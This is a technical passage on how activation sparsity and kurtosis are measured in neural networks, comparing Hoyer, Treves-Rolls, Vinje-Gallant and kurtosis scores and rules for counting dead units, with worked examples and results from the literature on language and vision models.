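In an untrained SwiGLU layer, the gate and up values are independent, so the ratio for their product is the product of their ratios. Multiplying the SiLU ratio of 0.669 by the normal ratio of 0.798 gives 0.534, which corresponds to a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.47. This is slightly higher than the ReLU baseline, even though half the ReLU outputs are zero and the SwiGLU layer has almost no zeros. The SwiGLU figure depends on the scale of the gate pre-activations. It tends towards 0.36 for very small pre-activations, where SiLU is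 nearly linear, and towards 0.55 for very large ones, where SiLU behaves like ReLU.

Trained networks complicate the comparison because their pre-activations are rarely centred on zero. In the small GPT model that Shvetsov and colleagues trained with ReLU, 89 percent of pre-activations were negative. Random normal values shifted down until 89 percent are negative give a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.75 and a Gini index of about 0.94 after ReLU. A Hoyer sparsity of 0.75 would suggest a good deal of structure in how the units share their activity if it were compared with the centred baseline of 0.44, but the shifted random values reach the same score only because most of them are negative, which the sparsity rate already measures. A useful baseline therefore matches the layer's width, activation function and share of negative pre-activations.

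### The measures neuroscientists use

Neuroscientists arrived at nearly the same score from a different direction. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, studied model networks that recall a whole stored pattern from part of it. The number of patterns such a network can store depends mainly on a quantity later known as the activity fraction:

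$$A = \frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ are the firing rates. If each cell is either silent or fires at one fixed rate, $A$ is the share of cells that fire. For graded rates, $A$ is the effective number of active cells divided by $n$. When $A$ is small, the number of storable patterns per connection grows in proportion to $1/(A\ln(1/A))$, so reducing $A$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that number about fivefold.

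Some papers call $A$ itself "sparseness", although a high value means dense activity. Rolls and Tovee (1995) do so in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, which studies face-responsive cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They recorded each cell's responses to 68 images, 23 of them faces, and found an average $A$ of 0.65.

When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate, the average fell to 0.33. This is the Rising Tide criterion in reverse, since removing a constant from every response makes the responses look more concentrated. They put more weight on the unsubtracted figure, partly because a downstream cell receives the full firing rate, not the change from rest. The same reasoning applies to a feed-forward layer, where the output matrix multiplies the activation itself. Subtracting each unit's mean activation before computing Hoyer sparsity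 would therefore measure how concentrated the deviations from the mean are, rather than the activations that the output matrix multiplies.

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled $A$ so that it runs from 0 for dense to 1 for sparse. Their score is the one that separated networks A and B in the discussion of population and lifetime sparsity. It has the same structure as Hoyer's:

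$$S_{\text{VG}} = \frac{1-A}{1-1/n}, \qquad H = \frac{1-\sqrt{A}}{1-1/\sqrt{n}}$$

For a fixed number of values, the two scores rank any two rows in the same order, but their scales differ. The Vinje–Gallant score is never lower than Hoyer sparsity, and for [0, 1, 3, 5] it is 0.562. Vinje and Gallant played films to macaques and measured how selectively 61 cells in the primary visual cortex responded to the frames. The average score was 41 percent when the picture covered only the area that directly drives the cell, and 62 percent when the picture was four times as wide. Over a five-second film of about 360 frames, a Vinje–Gallant score of 62 percent corresponds to a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.40.

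The Vinje–Gallant score depends much less on width. With 10 percent of units equally active, it is 0.909 for 100 units and 0.900 for 10,000, because its denominator contains $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out the denominator gives $1 - A$, the shorter formula in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*. This version meets all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria but wasn't among the fifteen measures they compared, so their finding about the Gini index holds only for those fifteen.

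*Creative destruction*, a simulation of activity in mammalian brain networks, gives a Treves–Rolls value of 0.64 for a standard normal distribution. This agrees with the baseline above, since 0.798 squared is 0.637. The figure holds only for absolute values, because the positive and negative values in a normal sample nearly cancel when added.

Studies of artificial networks have adopted both conventions. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* averages $A$ over hidden units, so low values indicate sparse activity. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses the Vinje–Gallant score, for which high values indicate sparse activity. The label "sparseness" alone therefore doesn't show which convention a number follows.

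### Negative activations

GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU layers produce negative activations, so both formulas need absolute values. Hoyer's original formula takes them explicitly. Software written for ReLU outputs may omit this step, which causes no error until someone uses the software with another activation function.

For example, pre-activations of 2, −1, −0.5 and −2 give GELU outputs of about 1.95, −0.159, −0.154 and −0.046. Computed from the absolute values of these outputs, Hoyer sparsity is 0.82 and the Gini index is 0.62. If the signs are kept, the negative outputs reduce the sum in both formulas, and the scores rise to 1.19 and 1.01. A score above 1 is a sign of this mistake, but on other data the wrong score could look plausible.

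A third option is to set the negative outputs to zero, which gives a Hoyer sparsity of 1 here, the same as ReLU would on these pre-activations. This is useful for comparison with a ReLU network, but the result describes a modified layer. Absolute values are better for measuring the layer as it runs, because a negative activation changes the output as much as a positive one of the same size.

### Dependence on the chosen basis

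All of these scores depend on the coordinate system used for the vector. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a Hoyer sparsity of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a Hoyer sparsity of 0. Rotation preserves the L2 norm but can change the L1 norm.

The units in the hidden layer of a feed-forward network are a good choice of coordinates because the activation function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the pre-activations would generally change what the network computes. The residual stream has no such function. In a simplified transformer without coordinate-specific scaling, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weight matrices to compensate would change the stream's Hoyer sparsity but not the model's outputs. A score for the residual stream therefore describes the stored coordinates and may reveal little about the computation.

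Even in the hidden layer, the scale of each coordinate is not fixed. The rescaling described under CETT, which makes one unit's activation ten times larger and its output weights ten times smaller, also works for ReLU units. Applying it to the last unit in [0, 1, 3, 5] gives [0, 1, 3, 50]. Hoyer sparsity rises from 0.48 to 0.92 and the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.70, while L0 with a zero threshold stays at 3. Satisfying the Scaling criterion does not prevent this, because the criterion covers only multiplying all the units by the same factor.

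Multiplying each activation by the length of its output column before computing the score removes this dependence, as it does for CETT. Lifetime sparsity doesn't need this correction because all its values come from the same unit, so the unit's scale cancels.

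## Computing and reading kurtosis

Kurtosis needs no threshold either, and like Hoyer sparsity it stays the same when every activation doubles. It raises values to the fourth power, so a unit with ten times the activation of its neighbour contributes 10,000 times as much to the sum. A high kurtosis can therefore mean that most units are inactive, or only that one unit has a very large activation.

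### Versions that share the name

In statistics, kurtosis normally means the centred version, which first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the values:

$$K = \frac{\frac1n\sum_j (a_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_j (a_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Values from a normal distribution give 3. Excess kurtosis is $K - 3$, so the same values give 0. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean gives the uncentred ratio of the mean fourth power to the squared mean square:

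$$U = \frac{\frac1n\sum_j a_j^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_j a_j^2\right)^2}$$

Hurley and Rickard use sums in place of averages, so their version lacks a factor of $n$:

$$\kappa_4 = \frac{\sum_j a_j^4}{\left(\sum_j a_j^2\right)^2} = \frac{U}{n}$$

The four versions give very different numbers for the list [0, 1, 3, 5]:

| Version | Normal values | [0, 1, 3, 5] | List duplicated | One zero added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
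| Centred | 3 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| Excess | 0 | −1.43 | −1.43 | −1.18 |
| Uncentred | 3 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| Sum | 3/n | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Papers often report "kurtosis" without specifying the version. SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns excess kurtosis by default. A negative value is always excess kurtosis, because the other versions cannot be negative.

Hurley and Rickard's version fails three criteria, two of them because of the missing factor. Duplicating the list halves the score when it should stay the same, and adding a zero leaves it unchanged when it should rise. With the factor restored, duplication has no effect and an added zero multiplies the score by $(n+1)/n$, so the uncentred ratio meets five of the six criteria, as many as Hoyer sparsity.

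The factor also changes how to read their experiment in which they drew more and more values from a Poisson distribution with mean 5 and listed kurtosis among the three measures that converge. Their version converges to zero, because it is about 1.73 divided by the number of values. The uncentred ratio converges to 1.73.

The uncentred ratio still fails the Robin Hood criterion. Hurley and Rickard's counter-example changes [0.3, 1, 2] to [0.31, 0.99, 2] by moving 0.01 from the 1 to the 0.3. This transfer should lower the score, but the ratio rises from 1.969 to 1.976. The denominator falls by about 0.5 percent, while the sum of fourth powers falls by only 0.2 percent because most of it comes from the 2, which doesn't change.

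### Scores for an on/off unit

A unit that outputs 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest has simple formulas for both main versions:

$$U = \frac1p, \qquad K = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

| Inputs on which the unit is on | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 98 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 998 |

Centred kurtosis is the same for a unit that is on for 1 percent of inputs and a unit that is on for 99 percent, because a rare silence lies as far from the mean as a rare firing does. Skewness, the corresponding third-moment statistic, distinguishes the two units because it is positive for the rarely active one and negative for the rarely silent one.

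The scores also rise unevenly as units become active less often. A drop from 50 to 10 percent of inputs adds 8 to the uncentred ratio, while a drop from 1 to 0.1 percent adds 900. Hurley and Rickard saw the same steep rise near the sparse end in their test with on/off values, and they warn that it makes kurtosis awkward to optimise. It also distorts averages, so the median summarises a layer better than the mean. If 99 units are on for 10 percent of inputs and one is on for 0.1 percent, the mean uncentred ratio is 19.9, although the median is 10.

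### Random baselines and the sample ceiling

A normal distribution is the right baseline for pre-activations, but the activation function raises the kurtosis. For ReLU applied to standard normal values, the mean square is 1/2 and the mean fourth power is 3/2, so the uncentred kurtosis is 1.5/0.25 = 6. The mean is 0.399, and subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.341 and a fourth moment of 0.628, which gives a centred kurtosis of about 5.4.

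The same calculation for other functions gives these limits for a very wide untrained layer:

| Values | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU | 6 | 5.4 |
| GELU | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| SiLU | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Squared ReLU | 23 | 25 |
| SwiGLU intermediate values | 22 | 22 |

The SwiGLU figure is high because the ratios for the gate and up values multiply, as they do for Hoyer sparsity, giving 7.3 × 3 ≈ 22. A kurtosis of 20 is therefore ordinary for the intermediate values of a gated layer, though it would be remarkable for the pre-activations of a plain one.

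As with Hoyer sparsity, the baseline rises when most pre-activations are negative. Shvetsov and colleagues found that 89 percent were negative in GPT-nano. For random normal values with the same share below zero, the uncentred ratio after ReLU is about 36.

The number of values sets an upper limit. The most extreme list has one value that differs from all the others, which is the on/off unit with $p = 1/n$. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

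$$U_{\max} = n, \qquad K_{\max} = n - 2 + \frac{1}{n-1}$$

Centred kurtosis across a layer of 64 units cannot exceed about 62, while a layer of 14,336 units can reach 14,334. The number of tokens sampled limits a single unit's kurtosis across inputs in the same way. A unit that fires on one token in 10,000 has a centred kurtosis of 9,998 on unlimited text, but a sample of 1,000 tokens cannot give more than 998. In most such samples the unit would never fire, and the formula would give 0/0.

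### Across inputs or across units

Lifetime kurtosis is computed down a column of the activation table and describes how selective one unit is. Population kurtosis is computed along a row and describes whether a few units dominate on one input. The two can differ greatly.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and each unit's value varies normally across inputs with a standard deviation of 1. Unit 1 has a mean of 100 and the others have a mean of 0. Across inputs, every unit has a kurtosis of 3, so none is selective. Across units, the kurtosis is about 825 on every input, because unit 1's value is always far from the others.

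Pooling the values from all tokens and units into one list mixes variation across tokens with variation across units. You cannot tell from the kurtosis of that list whether the extreme values come from one unit, one token or neither.

### One extreme value

Three rows of 100 units show how little kurtosis across units can have to do with the number of active ones:

| Activations | L0 | Uncentred | Centred |
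|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 1, 50 at 2 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| The same, with one of the 2s raised to 40 | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| 10 at 1, 90 at 0 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |

Every unit in the second row is active, yet the row's centred kurtosis is almost twelve times that of the third row, where 90 units are inactive. Deleting the unit at 40 would lower the score to about 1. Even a small outlier can produce a high centred kurtosis. If 99 units are at 1 and one is at 1.01, centred kurtosis reaches its ceiling of 98, while the uncentred ratio is 1.00.

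Trained language models do contain such values. Shvetsov and colleagues found activation spikes in the early layers of GPT-nano whichever activation function they used. They measured the range of the values entering the output matrix, which for ReLU is simply the largest activation. In the second layer, squared ReLU made the spikes much bigger:

| Activation function | Range in layer 2 | Test loss |
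|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 42.2 | 3.290 |
| GELU | 42.7 | 3.260 |
| Squared ReLU, run 1 | 1,055.0 | 3.251 |
| Squared ReLU, run 2 | 248.7 | 3.233 |
| Squared ReLU, run 3 | 178.3 | 3.236 |
| Squared ReLU, clipped at 50 | 50.0 | 3.236 |
| Squared ReLU, clipped at 15 | 15.0 | 3.242 |

Squaring alone can explain the increase. An activation of 1,055 comes from a pre-activation of about 32.5, and the other two runs peaked at pre-activations of about 16 and 13. All three are lower than the 42.2 the ReLU network reached.

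The squared ReLU network also had slightly fewer zeros than the ReLU network, even though its largest activations were larger. In the first run, 84.2 percent of its pre-activations were negative, compared with 89.0 percent with ReLU.

The spikes begin in the feed-forward layer. Over 23 runs, the values entering it ranged on average from about −7 to 7, while the largest activations averaged 39. The weights in the spiking layers were no larger than elsewhere, so Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that a few token vectors line up closely with particular rows of the input matrix. Another group had attributed spikes in SwiGLU models to multiplying the gate and up values, but that explanation doesn't apply to GPT-nano, which has no gate.

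Clipping sets every activation above a limit to that limit. With the limit at 50, the loss was nearly identical in three runs, whereas without clipping it varied from 3.233 to 3.251. Shvetsov and colleagues suggest that the lower limit of 15 removes some useful large activations. The loss gap of 0.006 between the two limits is small, but it may be real because the loss varied so little across runs with the limit at 50. The spikes were not clearly harmful, since run 2 had a spike of nearly 250 and the lowest loss in the table.

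They also examined six pretrained models. In the two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, the widest range in any layer was 9 to 12 times the median across layers. In the four vision models, no layer's range exceeded 4 times the median. They suspect that the spikes come from tokens with a special role, such as the first token.

### Outliers in the residual stream

The best-known use of kurtosis across coordinates is on the residual stream, not the hidden units of the feed-forward layer. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why a few coordinates of the stream carry extreme values. In a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in a test batch of 131,072 tokens.

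Kurtosis doesn't require choosing a threshold like 6, and it has a predicted value. If nothing causes the network to favor some coordinates over others, each feature it represents should point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are approximately normally distributed, and so are those of a sum of many such directions. The kurtosis across the coordinates of one token's activation vector, averaged over many tokens, should then be 3, the value for a normal distribution.

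The measured values were far higher. After a fixed random rotation of the same vectors, kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, which shows that the extreme values depend on the original coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis above 3 implies preferred coordinates, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out, because normally distributed features would give 3 in any coordinates.

They then looked for the cause of the heavy tails by elimination. The tails remained when they replaced the normalisation step with one that treats all coordinates alike. They also trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it, so that the stream and the layers used different coordinates. These models reached essentially the same loss, and kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause,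 because it scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates.

A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared 12-million-parameter models trained on simple stories that were identical except for the optimizer. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed close to 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which lacks Adam's per-parameter scaling. The post calls this conclusive. The comparison is clean, but the models were very small and the text was very simple.

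Recent interest in kurtosis comes mostly from quantization, which stores numbers with few bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If evenly spaced levels span −100 to 100, they are about 13 apart, and 1 and 5 are stored as the same value. One extreme coordinate can force a range this wide and ruin the precision of all the others.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers during training. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that does not favour particular coordinates, simplified the normalisation and added a learned projection to the embeddings. They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. After 4-bit quantization, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained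 with Adam averaged 26.5.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the optimiser's contribution still has to be separated from that of the architectural changes. The small-model experiment isolates the optimiser but provides little evidence about scale, while the large-model experiment does the reverse. The two kurtosis figures are also hard to compare. Given the sample ceiling, an excess of 1,818.56 requires at least 1,824 values, so no single token in the 1,280-coordinate model of Elhage and colleagues could have produced it.

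Low kurtosis is only a rough predictor of resistance to quantization. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam and Muon on eight benchmarks. The Muon models lost less accuracy under quantization on six benchmarks but had lower activation kurtosis on only four. On ARC-e, for example, they lost less accuracy despite slightly higher kurtosis.

Other recent measurements vary by layer and by architecture. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026), the kurtosis of a fine-tuned transformer rises from 9 at the embeddings to 73 at layer 4 and 271 at layer 11. Across the same layers, the share of energy (the sum of squares) in the top 1 percent of values rises from 15 to 55 percent. For normally distributed values, that share would be about 8 percent. Kurtosis alone does not determine the share, since the final pooling module has the same kurtosis as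 layer 4 but holds 53 percent of its energy in the top 1 percent of values, compared with 37 percent at layer 4.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) computed kurtosis for each channel in six architectures. Kurtosis stayed below 10 in models with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. Qwen2.5, which uses standard attention, had spikes above 30, especially in its attention projections.

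Kurtosis may also give early warning of failed training. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) tracked it in models with 1.5 billion parameters. A modified architecture matched the baseline's loss, with kurtosis up to orders of magnitude lower in some activations. In a run that eventually failed, kurtosis became abnormal long before the loss diverged. The paper compares only one failed run with one successful run, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

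Engineers can also lower kurtosis without retraining the model, by rotating the activations. A random rotation brings it to about 3, and *KurTail* (2025) learns a rotation that pushes it towards 1.8, the value for a uniform distribution, because evenly spaced quantization levels suit uniformly distributed values. Like Hoyer sparsity, kurtosis in the residual stream therefore depends on the coordinates used to store the activations, so it is weak evidence about how many features are active.

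Kurtosis also doesn't identify which coordinate is the outlier. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) uses excess kurtosis only to measure outlier size and tracks the most prominent coordinate separately. One measure is the share of layers in which that coordinate is the largest outlier. Another compares its size on the first token with its size across the whole text, which shows whether the outlier is concentrated at the start.

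### Selective units

Kurtosis computed across inputs can help to find units that respond to something specific. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialisation. For every unit in one model, they found the most strongly correlated unit in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated layer from each of these correlations, and called a unit universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 units qualified.

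Gurnee and colleagues found that the pre-activations of universal units had very high kurtosis and positive skewness, which means they were usually negative and occasionally very positive. The other units typically had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution. The universal units usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to a single word, to a comma in the previous position or to medical text.

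That supports using kurtosis to shortlist units for inspection, but it does not establish that a unit with high kurtosis is interpretable, because the units were selected by universality and their kurtosis was measured afterwards. An interpretable unit can also have low kurtosis. A pure cosine wave has a kurtosis of 1.5, so a unit that follows one, roughly as units in the modular-addition network do, would have a lower kurtosis than a random unit despite having a clear explanation.

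In the paper, Gurnee and colleagues use "activation sparsity" for the fraction of activations above zero, so a high value means the unit is often active. They also compute kurtosis over a unit's effects on the scores of all the words in the vocabulary, not over its activations. A unit that raises only the scores of years between 1700 and 2050 has high kurtosis by this measure, however often it fires.

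The recording position matters as much for kurtosis as for L0. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports kurtosis values of 3.66 and 3.94 for GPT-2 activations on two datasets, with a skewness of almost exactly 0. GELU outputs from random pre-activations would have a centred kurtosis of about 6 and a clear positive skew, so these activations were probably recorded somewhere other than the GELU output.

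Heavy tails also affect how many units appear dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a formula for how many features will never fire in networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. The formula assumes normally distributed signals. Where kurtosis (which must mean excess kurtosis here) was near zero, the formula was accurate to within 1 percent. Where it exceeded 0.5, the formula predicted 5 to 9 percent too many dead features. In heavy-tailed layers, the largest signal in a sample can lie 8 or 9 standard deviations from the mean, which is enough to activate features that would stay inactive on normally distributed data.

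## Counting dead units

A dead unit is one that never counts as active on a stated sample of inputs. The count of dead units therefore depends on the rule for "active" and the sample size, both of which vary across published counts.

### Rules for calling a unit dead

The simplest rule, which suits ReLU networks, is to count a unit as dead if its activation is zero on every sampled input. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied this rule to OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using a large and varied text collection. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the units never activated. The dead units were in the early part of the network, where many live units responded only to particular tokens or short token sequences.

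Later work applies the same rule to different samples. Wild and Anderson look for units that stay at zero throughout a batch of 8,192 tokens. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) train gated ReLU models with an L1 penalty and call a unit dead if it stays at zero for a whole training step, about a million tokens.

Another rule sets a cut-off for a unit's largest activation. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, count a unit as dead if its activation stays below 0.01 on every image in their test data. They found no dead units in the late layers of three convolutional networks. In the last block of three vision transformers, 5.27 percent of units were dead in ViT-B/16, 6.57 percent in ViT-L/32, and all of them in ViT-L/16.

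Oikarinen and Weng then deleted that whole block, and the model's classification accuracy did not change. This is better evidence than the cut-off alone, because it tests whether the units affect the output. In the last block they recorded activations only at the one position that the classifier reads, so a unit that fires only elsewhere in the image would count as dead. This does not matter here, because values at the other positions never reach the classifier.

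Research on plasticity usually compares each unit with the rest of its layer. The dormancy score divides a unit's average absolute activation by the layer's average:

$$s_j = \frac{E|a_j|}{\frac1n\sum_k E|a_k|}$$

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the layer's average, and calls the unit τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. The scores in a layer always average 1, so this rule cannot detect a layer in which every unit is equally weak. If all the units in the last block of ViT-L/16 had the same tiny average activation, each would score 1. One unit with very large activations can also make the others look dormant. If 99 units average 1 and one averages 1,000, the layer's average is about 11 and the 99 units each score about 0.09.

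The last kind of rule looks at the slope of the activation function, because a unit with almost no slope receives almost no training signal. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, call a unit saturated on an input if the slope there is below 0.001 in magnitude. The range of pre-activations that meets this criterion depends on the function:

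| Function | Saturated pre-activations |
|---|---|
| ReLU | all negative values |
| GELU | below about −3.8 |
| SiLU | below about −9 |
| Tanh | below about −4.1 or above about 4.1 |
| Leaky ReLU with a negative slope of 0.01 | none |

(GELU and SiLU also have zero slope at the bottom of their dips, but the band around that point is too narrow to matter.)

Lillo and Cheney count a unit as dead if it is saturated, meaning stuck on a flat part of the activation function, or if its output is negligible for its layer. In small image classifiers that learned new classes in sequence, about 45 percent of units were dead when the slope for negative inputs was close to zero. Networks with more dead units tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.51). The correlation with gradient size was much weaker (−0.11), which fits somewhat poorly with the idea that dead units reduce accuracy by blocking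 gradients.

These rules can disagree about the same unit. The table below applies them to four imaginary units in a GELU layer whose average absolute activation is 0.1, with τ set to 0.01:

| Behaviour of the unit | Never above zero | Maximum below 0.01 | Dormancy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation always −1 | dead | dead | alive | alive |
| Pre-activation always −5 | dead | dead | dormant | saturated |
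| Pre-activation 5 on one input in 10,000, otherwise −5 | alive | alive | dormant | saturated on 99.99% of inputs |
| Activation always 0.005 | alive | dead | alive | alive |

Only the unit at −5 is dead under every rule. The unit that fires on one input in 10,000 might be useful, for example by detecting a rare word, but the dormancy rule groups it with the dead unit because its average activation is so low.

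### Why the zero rule fails for GELU and SwiGLU

Researchers state the zero rule in two ways, "never nonzero" and "never above zero". The two are equivalent for ReLU but give very different counts for GELU.

If a dead unit is one whose activation is never nonzero, a GELU or SiLU network has practically none, because exact zeros are rare and a dead unit would have to produce one on every token. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) found that only 0.0002 percent of activations after SiLU were exactly zero in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

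The "never above zero" test has the opposite problem in a GELU layer, because it counts as dead every unit whose pre-activation is never positive. One example is the unit at −1 in the table above, which outputs −0.16 on every input and so shifts the layer's output by a constant amount. The unit can also still learn, because the slope of GELU at −1 is about −0.08. A cut-off on the largest activation has the same problem unless it uses absolute values.

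In a SwiGLU layer, the "never above zero" test doesn't even identify the units whose gate pre-activations are always negative. Such a unit has a positive activation whenever its up value is also negative, which could be about half the time. For example, a gate value of −0.2 times an up value of −3 gives an activation of 0.6.

For these layers, I would record the maximum length of each unit's output vector over the sample, measured as for CETT, and set a cut-off relative to the layer's typical output. The cut-off is still arbitrary, so it needs a check like the one on ViT-L/16. I would set all the supposedly dead units to zero at once and measure the loss on new text. Gated layers that use ReLU, like those of Cetin and colleagues, don't have this problem because a gate value of zero makes the product zero.

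### How much text a count needs

Suppose a unit fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the tokens in the sample are independent. The chance that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N$$

For a unit that fires once in 10,000 tokens, this gives a 44 percent chance of looking dead in a batch of 8,192. The table compares that batch with a sample of 1,048,576 tokens, the size of one training step for Cetin and colleagues:

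| True firing rate | Looks dead in 8,192 tokens | Looks dead in 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44% | almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 35% |

The same formula shows what a silent sample rules out. Setting $(1-p)^N$ to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound on the firing rate, at 95 percent confidence, of

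$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a unit never fires over 8,192 independent tokens, its firing rate is probably below about 1 in 2,700. Over 1,048,576 tokens, the bound is about 1 in 350,000. To show that a unit fires less than once in 100,000 tokens, a researcher needs about 300,000 independent tokens with no firings.

This bound applies to one unit at a time, but in a wide layer many live units can look dead by chance. If 10,000 units each fire on average once in 10,000 tokens, about 4,400 will be silent in a batch of 8,192 tokens and about 3,600 will fire exactly once. A large number of units that fire only once therefore suggests that more text would reveal more live units.

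Tokens from the same text are not independent, which weakens the bound. For example, if one text in 500 is about chess, a unit that fires on 5 percent of the tokens in those texts and never elsewhere still has an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. But a batch of 8,192 tokens from 16 texts has a 97 percent chance of containing no chess, so the unit will look dead 97 percent of the time, instead of the 44 percent expected if tokens were independent.

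For units like this one, the relevant sample size is 16 texts. If the unit fires in none of them, we can conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 17 percent of texts activate it. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents gives a much tighter bound for the same number of recorded activations. The model should still process the preceding text in each document, because a unit's response can depend on it.

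The network that adds numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so every unit can be tested on all of them. A unit that stays at zero on every input is dead for that task, with no statistical uncertainty.

### Sparsity among live units

Dead units make a layer look sparser than its live units are. The active fraction over the whole layer equals the share of live units multiplied by the active fraction among them. Dividing it by the share of live units removes the effect.

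Excluding dead units makes a large difference in the first layer (layer 0) of the transformer that Wild and Anderson trained. About 1,340 of the layer's 32,768 units fire on an average token, or 4.1 percent. Only about 4,360 units fire anywhere in the batch, so an average token activates 31 percent of the units in use. In layer 5, nearly every unit fires somewhere in the batch, so excluding dead units barely changes the figure, which is about 3 percent.

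The correction also changes how the layers rank by density. Layer 0 is unremarkable when the calculation includes every unit, but among live units it is about three times as dense as any other layer. Layers 1 to 3 have densities between 8.6 and 10 percent, and layer 4 has a density of 3 percent.

Dead units account for much less of the sparsity in the models Cetin and colleagues trained. With their recommended penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has an average of 29 active units out of 5,632 per layer, and over 30 percent of its units are dead. Excluding 30 percent of the units as dead raises the active fraction from 0.5 to 0.7 percent, so the live units are still more than 99 percent sparse.

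Engineers have reason to count the zeros of dead units separately from those of live units. Deleting a dead unit permanently shrinks the weight matrices, but saving computation from a live unit's zeros requires finding them again on every token.

Leaving out dead units also changes the averages of other statistics. Oikarinen and Weng score each explanation of a unit by how well it predicts the unit's activations. In ViT-B/16, leaving out the dead units raised the average score of their best method from 0.349 to 0.363, although the explanations of the remaining units did not change.

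### Near-zero weights in ReLU models

Lomeli and colleagues looked for dead units in the weights instead of the activations. They trained gated language models with ReLU, SiLU, or a random mixture of the two, in which each negative pre-activation goes through SiLU with probability $p$ and through ReLU otherwise. The mixture lets some training signal through to units with negative pre-activations. For the last 5 percent of training, the mixture models switched to plain ReLU.

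| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Function at test time | Zeros | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | SiLU | 0.0002% | 2.122 |
| ReLU throughout | ReLU | 94.8% | 2.161 |
| Mixture with $p$ = 0.3, then ReLU | ReLU | 88.5% | 2.138 |
| Mixture with $p$ = 0.5, then ReLU | ReLU | 86.5% | 2.144 |

In the model trained with ReLU throughout, a large fraction of the rows of the gate matrix were nearly zero, with a length less than a thousandth of the average row's. A unit with such a row has a pre-activation close to zero for any input, and Lomeli and colleagues call it dead. They also found many pre-activations that were exactly zero.

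Checking the weights needs no sample of text, but it finds only some dead units. It misses a unit that has large weights but is dead because its pre-activation is always negative. A unit with tiny weights can still output tiny positive numbers, which the zero rule would count as activity.

These rows may shrink because of weight decay, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each training step. A ReLU unit that never fires gets no gradient to counteract the decay. Whether decay alone could explain the shrinkage depends on the learning rate, and the paper mentions two. If a unit were dead from the start, decay would shrink its weights about 1,200-fold over the 47,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.003, but less than sevenfold at 0.0008.

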